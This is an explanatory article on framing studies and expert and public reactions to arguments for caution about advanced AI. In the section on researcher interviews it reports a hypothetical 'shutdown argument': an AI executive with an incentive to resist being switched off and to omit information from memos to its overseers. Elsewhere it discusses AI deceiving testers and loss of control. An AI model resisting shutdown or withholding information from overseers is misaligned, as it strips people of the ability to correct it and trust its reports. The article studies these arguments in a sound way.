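# How framing affects acceptance of arguments for caution about advanced AI

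## What a frame is and how its effect is measured

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs stricter precautions than ordinary technologies do. They make this case for special caution in very different ways. Some warn of human extinction, while others point to lost jobs, fraud and harm to children, which are already happening or imminent. Others describe a government or company using AI to dominate everyone else, or a danger that all countries share and can reduce only by working together. Each of these is a frame, a way of presenting an issue that gives some considerations more weight than others. Whether an audience accepts the case may depend partly on which frame it hears, and researchers have studied this with experiments, polls and interviews.

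The results of framing studies are easy to misread because researchers use "framing" for two different operations and measure its effect in ways that answer different questions.

### The same facts in other words

Equivalence framing means stating logically identical information in different words. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 Americans. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a separate group in terms of deaths.

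| Version | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| | B: one-third chance that 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people will die | 22% |
| | D: one-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 will | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 live. B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the people offered A chose it, compared with 22% of those offered C. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

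They explain it with prospect theory, their model of choice under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. The certain option wins. For deaths the curve runs downward: 400 certain deaths weigh −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs about −16.3, so now the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves alone.)

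### Different facts, or the same facts in different proportions

Researchers could run a test like this on AI by telling half of an audience that an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the other half that the expert puts the chance of avoiding one at 95%. Nearly all experiments on AI messages instead use emphasis framing, which means stressing one consideration over others, so the content of the message changes along with its wording. Researchers use it because people who argue for caution mostly want to know which danger to talk about, and a message about extinction describes a different event from a message about unemployment.

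Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some members of a nationally representative online sample a text that presented AI as social progress and others a text that presented it as a Pandora's box. When asked about developing, funding and banning AI, readers of the progress text supported it more. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots did not affect support. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* describes two German experiments that similarly contrasted risk with progress, one using a news-style article and the other a chatbot.

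*Framing Theory* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, describes how emphasis can change a person's attitude without changing their beliefs. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum, Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is how good or bad the person finds the thing on consideration i, and wᵢ is how much that consideration counts. For example, a voter might rate fast AI development +5 for medicine and −6 for safety. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, her overall attitude is 3.5 − 1.8 = +1.7. If a speech about accidents shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, her attitude becomes 2.0 − 3.6 = −1.6, so she now opposes fast development even though her ratings for medicine and safety are the same.

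In practice a text about accidents may also teach her something, so that her −6 becomes a −9. That is ordinary persuasion, and an experimenter who sees only her final attitude cannot tell it from reweighting. In *The End of Framing as We Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that this problem is serious enough for communication scholars to give up the general word "framing", because one text in an emphasis experiment may beat another simply by containing the better argument. This matters little to a campaigner who only needs to know which of two leaflets works, but anybody who wants to conclude that "the extinction frame" works, rather than one particular text about extinction, needs to test several texts for each frame.

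Cacciatore and colleagues also expect a frame to affect only those listeners who already have a pattern of interpretation that it matches. They think loose use of the term has made framing effects look more widespread and more powerful than they are. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner pooled 138 experiments on political framing and concluded that its effects are real but limited.

### Belief, concern, support, salience and action

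People who discuss AI messaging often fail to distinguish the several effects a message can have on a person. Belief is the person's judgement of whether a risk is real, or how probable it is. Concern is how much the risk troubles them, which need not follow the probability. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at one in five and not worry about it. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure, such as a licensing law. Salience is how important they consider the issue compared with others, and action is what they do in response, from signing a petition to changing their vote.

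Even a simple measure of perceived risk depends on the question asked. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Either figure could be reported as "the share of Americans who think AI is dangerous."

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of European attitudes, found that beliefs about AI were linked to support for legal requirements largely through respondents' views on whether current regulation went far enough. Someone may therefore take AI risk seriously but oppose a new law because existing rules seem adequate. The data are correlational and cannot establish causation, but they are a reason not to infer support for a law from a measure of fear.

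Measuring an issue's salience requires ranking it against other issues, and many questions that seem to measure salience don't ask for a ranking. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. They did not have to put AI ahead of inflation or health care, and a voter who agrees may never think about the subject again. Conversely, Cacciatore and colleagues explain that heavy news coverage can make people think about an issue more, which media scholars call agenda-setting, without changing their opinion of it.

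The gap between attitude and action has the best experimental evidence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults in total. Some of them talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to win their signature for a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the conversation that changed opinion most differed from those that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. Conversations full of facts were among the best at raising support for a petition and, in the second study, the worst at getting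 people to sign it. Opinion changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

With only fifteen and eight data points, the analyses could have missed a moderate correlation. The finding about facts is harder to attribute to noise, because it appeared in a direct comparison as well as in the correlations. It is a good reason to distrust any claim that a message "works" when the researcher measured only opinions.

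### What each research design can show

In a randomized comparison, readers are assigned to texts at random, so the groups differ on average only in what they read, and a later difference between them is an effect of the text. A control group provides a baseline. Without one, the gap that Bingaman and colleagues found between readers of the two texts could mean that the hopeful text raised support, the ominous one lowered it, or both.

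The choice of control also matters. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, one group spent about six minutes co-writing a personal story in which funding cuts delay a medical appointment. A placebo group did a co-writing exercise with no policy content, so the novelty of co-writing cannot explain a difference between the two groups. A third group read an ordinary pro-science story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. These readers could guess what the researchers hoped to hear as easily as the first group could, so comparing the two removes the effect of that guess.

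A before-and-after survey with no control group gives much weaker evidence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard event on whether AI will cause human extinction. The speaker was Soares, who heads an institute that warns of this risk. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

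The talk may have caused some of that rise. But these people had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, they may have felt pressure to report a higher figure after the talk. No comparable audience heard a different lecture. Newcomers raised their figures most often: nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject did so, compared with none of the ten self-described experts. This is consistent with real learning, but newcomers may also be quicker to give the answer they think is expected.

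Campaigns often use MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set. In an invented example, 100 people see four messages for a law that would license AI developers, and each picks the best and the worst. A separate randomized experiment measures support for the law after each message and compares it with the 50% support in a control group that reads no message.

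| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score (most minus least) | Support after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | +30 | 61% |
| B | 30 | 15 | +15 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 25 | −5 | 59% |
| D | 10 | 50 | −40 | 58% |

Message D comes last by a wide margin but still raises support by eight points, only three fewer than the top message. The scores always add up to zero, so some message will look bad even if the whole set is good. The same picks could also come from a public in which A leaves support at 50% and D raises it to 56%, if the people who like A best already favour the law. MaxDiff is an inexpensive way to cut 30 candidate messages down to five, but it has no baseline, and it measures what people find compelling, which may not be what would change their minds.

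A dial test is finer-grained but narrower. Members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen, and the researcher sees which sentences sent the ratings up or down. That helps a speechwriter who suspects one phrase is putting listeners off. The groups are small, though, and a listener can enjoy a sentence without believing it. Some teams use group discussion to improve messages they also test in experiments. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers took frames from a first wave of survey experiments and retested and refined them in group sessions.

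In a forced-choice poll, respondents must pick one of two statements, for example that AI development should slow down or that it should speed up. The result shows which statement more people prefer to that particular alternative, and the majority might change if the alternative were milder. Respondents with no opinion must still pick one. Because everyone reads the same pair, the pollster can't tell whether either statement changed anyone's mind. Tversky and Kahneman also used a forced choice, but they learned about framing because they gave a second group a different version of the question.

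### An emphasis experiment step by step

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI and energy. The study did not concern extinction, but it used a control group, published its texts in full and measured belief, policy support and intentions separately. The sample was 2,142 American adults from Prolific, an online panel. The control group read nothing. Two groups read a hopeful message that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two other groups read an ominous message that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. In each pair of groups, one read a version that credited a scientist and the other read a version that credited a news article.

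Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the difference from the control group in points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Hopeful text | Ominous text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2* | +5.4 |
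| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3* |
| Planned use of AI chatbots | −0.6* | −9.3 |

The ominous text moved belief about the environment by 29 points and support for regulation by five. The evidence for the five-point shift is shaky. Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance which direction they expected, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027; a two-sided test would have given a value just above 0.05. Their abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of the hopeful text, although that result was not significant at the 5% level even on the one-sided test. Support for regulation may have moved less than belief partly because it was already fairly high, at 42 points in the control group, while belief started near the middle of the scale. Whether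 the source was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

The intentions do not consistently match the beliefs either. People who read the ominous text planned to use chatbots less but were no less willing to have an AI thermostat. The last two rows record plans rather than actions, and people stated those plans in the same session in which they read the text. Whether such effects last or survive an opponent's reply is a separate question.

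Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two texts also differ in topic as well as mood. The hopeful one is about buildings, while the ominous one is about AI in general. This matters for the subsidy result because the subsidy was for heating and cooling buildings. The hopeful text may have moved that answer by 15 points because hope persuades better than alarm, or because people had just read about what the subsidy would pay for.

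## The case for special caution and who disputes which step

A frame stresses one part of an argument, so frames are easier to compare with the whole argument in view. The case for special caution has four steps:

1. AI systems may come to outperform people at most tasks.
2. Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, or give their owners overwhelming power.
3. Nobody could undo some of the resulting failures, so society could not learn from them by trial and error.
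4. The ordinary rules for new products are therefore not enough.

People who resist the case for special caution do not all reject the same step, which matters when choosing a message. For example, an official may already fear that an advanced AI would turn on its makers, but expect a rival country to build it anyway. A vivid account of that danger gives this official no new reason for caution.

Each step has a defender in print. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) addresses the first. It was written by three of the writers behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, and two of their critics. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 writers thought such systems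 would more likely than not arrive within a decade. On the second step, even the critics agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has also warned of the power AI could give to a few owners.

On the third step, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that cockpits and operating theatres have checklists because people learned from earlier accidents, and that a new kind of risk offers no such lessons. On the fourth, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government measures, including limits on what companies may release.

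| Who objects | What they mainly dispute | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars of present harms | That AI will escape human control | The evidence is thin, and AI is already hurting people |
| Those who see AI as a normal technology | That change will be fast and mistakes irreversible | New technologies take decades to spread |
| Accelerationists | That AI is dangerous enough to slow down | Delay costs lives |
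| Officials concerned with national rivalry | That strict rules can work | Rival countries would not follow them |

### How fast AI could change the world

The fullest statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting those products adopted each have their own speed limit. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because every round of learning had to be safe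 for other people on the road, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

If they are right, people will see most problems while those problems are still small. So the argument about pace is also about whether society can learn by trial and error.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software, when the least cautious ones determine how fast AI spreads. By then 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. More importantly, the AI 2027 scenario depends on AI companies rather than hospitals. These companies would use AI to build better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and they face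 few regulators and adopt new models at once.

In the joint essay, both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build such a system without a long period of feedback from the outside world, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will get there much sooner. High test scores cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides already thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Evidence from inside AI companies could show whether such a discontinuity has occurred.

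### Whether people could correct the mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would catch a misaligned system early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before letting it handle anything important. A system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings, and protections elsewhere, such as secure power grids, would limit the damage it could do.

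The AI Futures Project accepts these methods for systems about as capable as people but doubts they would work against far more capable ones. It compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password stops a common criminal, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that its own employees work for the enemy, and no password policy removes that worry.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurement settled the question. A 10% estimate of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee. In the meantime, they see no sound basis for estimating the probability of catastrophic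 misalignment. Forecasters can't use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or calculate the odds from known possibilities, as poker players do with a deck of cards.

The AI Futures Project objects that estimates of nuclear war are no firmer than estimates of AI risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also recalls early March 2020, when many people thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to plan for. The asteroid is a poor example for setting speculative risks aside, because astronomers took the 2% estimate seriously enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a main goal of policy.

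Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk closer to one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

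With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance to 800 million. Even the lower estimate would justify a great deal of effort to reduce the risk. Price concludes that those who want to dismiss the risk carry the heavier burden of proof, as prosecutors do in a criminal court, because a mistake on their side would do much more harm.

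One objection, known to philosophers as Pascal's mugging, is that anybody could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that this worry concerns tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates baseless, so his answer will not persuade them. His rule works better against the weaker position that a danger nobody has demonstrated deserves no attention. The rule also does not settle what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that strict control of AI would concentrate power and leave society with a single point of failure, and anyone who accepts Price's rule ought to take that possibility seriously too.

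### Rules, delay and rivals

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes right but think they need stronger justification.

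Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument is that a ban on dangerous models would be hard to enforce. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI needs no equivalent material, its techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that freely downloadable models were at most a few months behind the best ones. A ban would therefore delay the spread of dangerous models by only a few months, and governments would need ever harsher powers to extend it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include fixing weak points in the computers of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

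Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Resilience also has a limit, since it helps only if somebody is left to recover. A person who expects loss of control to be permanent will not find it enough, which brings the dispute back to the third step. Lawmakers cannot always find a compromise between the two sides. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that releasing models openly would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Both sides support some of the same measures, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

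Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, both from 2023. He considers it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is software that people build and control, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. He also argues that delay is harmful because people will die of diseases and accidents that better AI would have prevented.

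The second point is serious. If AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would mean a million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the pause is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the pause would have to lower that chance by 0.75 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is far larger than that, but they also have to show that a pause would reduce it. The deaths from delay are therefore not enough to show that a pause is wrong, and Andreessen's case depends mostly on his claim that the danger is not real. His argument for that claim is weak against the usual worry, which is that a system with no survival instinct might still do great damage while pursuing a badly specified goal.

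Officials concerned with national rivalry can fully accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject strict rules. The critic Amber Sinha reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". If that is true, a country that restrains its own companies may lose to a less careful rival. One reason to take this worry seriously is that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, keeping powerful AI in a few hands would require unprecedented international coordination.

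However, they do not think rivalry excuses lax regulation. Leaving military AI aside, they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms itself, so it has its own reasons to regulate them, and countries never raced to build unsafe reactors. This is a good reply for ordinary accidents, but it fails for an AI system that escapes human control, because the damage would not stop at the border.

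### Evidence, priorities and the people who make the argument

Scholars of present harms study what AI does now, such as discrimination in hiring, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects their objections. They complain that people who warn of extinction seldom explain how AI would cause it, put numbers on catastrophe without evidence, and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. They also tend to give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens, whereas many people who work on extinction risk want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Someone could therefore accept that the risk of extinction is real and still prefer to spend additional money on fixing biased software.

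In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars thought the dominant stories, whether of salvation or takeover, misled the public and crowded out discussion of everyday uses of AI. The interviews are evidence of what a selected group of academics believed about the public, which the study did not measure directly. Experiments can test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

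People who worry about loss of control reply that their critics often ridicule them instead of arguing, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". Price adds that society can attend to both kinds of risk. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called existential warnings "fearmongering", arguing that its editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading scientists so confidently.

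The critics also object to the people making the argument. They describe the AI safety community as small and unusually uniform, made up largely of well-off, highly educated white men, and suspect that such a group overlooks harms that fall mainly on other people. In the fullest sociological study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the field's roots to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. They describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions draw people into the field and reinforce shared beliefs, which members then take into companies, universities and policy organisations.

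The study affects how much weight to give to agreement. If a hundred people learned to estimate the risk from the same forums, their similar answers count for less than a hundred independent judgements would. But the origin of a belief does not make it false, and climate science also has its own conferences and career paths. Price advises decision-makers to listen to experts and to ignore attacks on their motives unless the attacks bear on credibility. For a sceptic, shared training in the conclusion does bear on credibility. However, prominent scientists outside that community have also issued warnings, and the social history of the field is not a rebuttal to their arguments.

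### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues say journalists often caricature this debate as a fight between "AI ethics", which focuses on present harms, and "AI safety", which focuses on extinction. They find that the two groups do disagree, especially about how likely AI is to escape control. But both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, neither trusts technology companies to police themselves, and they support many of the same rules. Other groups fit neither side, including open-source programmers, security professionals and people in poorer countries. The paper reviews published arguments and does not include a count of how many people hold each combination of views.

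In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* placed views on two separate scales, one for how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. The four disputes above support the paper's main point. Accelerationists tend to agree with the safety community that AI will be enormously powerful, but disagree about whether to fear it. Narayanan and Kapoor share the present-harms scholars' doubts about superintelligence, but they expect AI to transform the economy. Some critics of the industry think even that goes too far. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label as well.

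Politics can still push people into two sides, because a vote on a bill has only two, even if people have four or five different reasons for how they vote. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a group in 2024, largely to oppose an AI safety bill in California. This allied scholars and advocates who disagreed with the bill's reasoning with companies that objected to its costs.

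### What experts, voters and local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Two surveys show how people outside the debate saw these arguments around the time ChatGPT appeared. Neither describes opinion in 2026.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered American voters. The survey covered 18 risks, ranging from loss of privacy and biased decisions to terrorism, war between the United States and China, and human extinction. Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each risk was within a decade or two and how bad it would be.

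Voters rated the risks as both likelier and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap was larger for damage. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Voters were especially worried about misuse by terrorists, and more voters than experts wanted to slow or pause AI development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies.

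Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the dispute over near-term versus long-term risks is largely unnecessary, since ordinary respondents worry about both. Their averages don't quite show this, because a sample split evenly between two hostile camps would also produce moderate averages. About 1.5% of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed completed the survey, so the expert sample may also overrepresent people who were unusually worried or unusually relaxed.

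The questionnaire had framing effects of its own. All respondents read in the introduction that advanced AI "is expected to transform society" as it outperforms humans at more and more tasks, so they had been given most of the argument's first step before they answered anything. Most of the 18 items included an example of how the harm might happen, such as people losing control of a food supply that AI had automated, but the item on extinction was a single sentence with no example. This may explain some of the difference in perceived likelihood.

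Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 about a year later.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
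| Republicans who say so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who say so | 75% | 84% |

ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the change, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events in the same year may have contributed. Republicans and Democrats expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed much more over what to do about them, another case in which similar beliefs did not lead to similar policy support. Across the two waves, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed.

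The harms most officials expected were more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). Most also favoured stricter data privacy (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair (72%), among other measures. Governments apply regulations of this kind to many products. An official could support all of them and still reject the fourth step, so the rise from 56% to 74% does not measure how many had come to think that AI needs stricter care than other technologies.

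## How machine-learning researchers respond to safety arguments

Officials and voters often look to machine-learning researchers to judge whether the danger from advanced AI is real, and some of those researchers could do the technical work that would reduce it. The most direct studies of how they react to safety arguments date from 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Later surveys measure researchers' beliefs better but provide less evidence about what might change their minds.

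### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who works on bringing researchers into AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Ninety-two had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and five came through informal recommendations. Gates recruited people by cold email, paid them, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* contains 11 of the interviews.

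Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. One, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and avoid running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn these instructions into a precise mathematical target, so the AI might pursue something slightly different.

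The shutdown argument is that advanced AI systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. An AI chief executive, for example, would have this incentive even without a survival instinct, because it cannot make a profit once it is off. If people approve its plans after reading a one-page memo, it may do better by leaving some information out.

| Response | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
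|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Gave no answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

The last row overlaps with the first because people hedged or changed their minds as they talked. At least 18 called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, and at least 15 did the same with the shutdown argument. So a majority accepted each argument only if one counts everyone who called it valid at any point. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked the sorting systematically.

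Researchers often responded to the alignment argument by saying that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, or that tests would catch a bad system before release. Some pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned too, or that perfect alignment is unnecessary. Researchers mostly responded to the shutdown argument by saying that nobody would give an AI such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen researchers worried more about misuse, and 11 thought humanity faced worse dangers.

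In many of these replies, researchers accept that an AI could end up with the wrong goal but deny that the mistake would do lasting damage. To persuade them, one has to explain why testing and supervision would fail, which a more vivid picture of the disaster doesn't do.

Gates concludes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that expecting very capable AI to arrive at all was roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. This was a real obstacle in 2022, when 30 of the 97 researchers said at some point that such AI would never arrive, though nine of those 30 also said at some point that it would. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, but this is one of a great many correlations in the analysis, some of which would look impressive by chance.

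### What the 51% means

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

The reply rate was 95%, so people who ignored the email can hardly have distorted the result. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, and a researcher who came away with better reasons for dismissing the danger could truthfully answer yes. Those who had accepted the alignment argument answered yes less often (45%) than the others (about 60%). There was also no comparison group, and Gates had both paid for and conducted the interviews. The 51% who answered yes are good evidence that a long conversation can have a lasting effect on people, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more worried.

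During the interviews, 13 people expressed some interest in doing alignment research, but none of them later reported doing anything new in their work. All 12 who did report something new had either said no to alignment research or not answered that question. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that people who express interest will act on it. Gates thinks researchers need to hear about specific projects close to the work they already do.

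### Eight introductions to the subject

In December 2022, Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns published a pilot study of introductory materials. About 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each went through all eight pieces. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

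Five of the pieces were by AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Another was a talk by Gates about the 2022 interviews. The other two were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern methods and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. The table gives each piece's rank, with a range for ties.

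| Author | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the introductions people in the AI safety community like best may be the wrong ones for machine-learning researchers.

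Cotra's essay tied with Russell's and Schulman's for informativeness but came below them on agreement. Participants could apparently learn from a piece without accepting it. With only 28 participants, though, the order in the middle of the table could easily change in another sample.

### Acceptance by omission

Steinhardt's winning piece was a series of blog posts. Participants read the introduction and the first three posts. The posts compare an engineering approach to AI risk, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which starts from thought experiments about far more advanced systems. They barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk.

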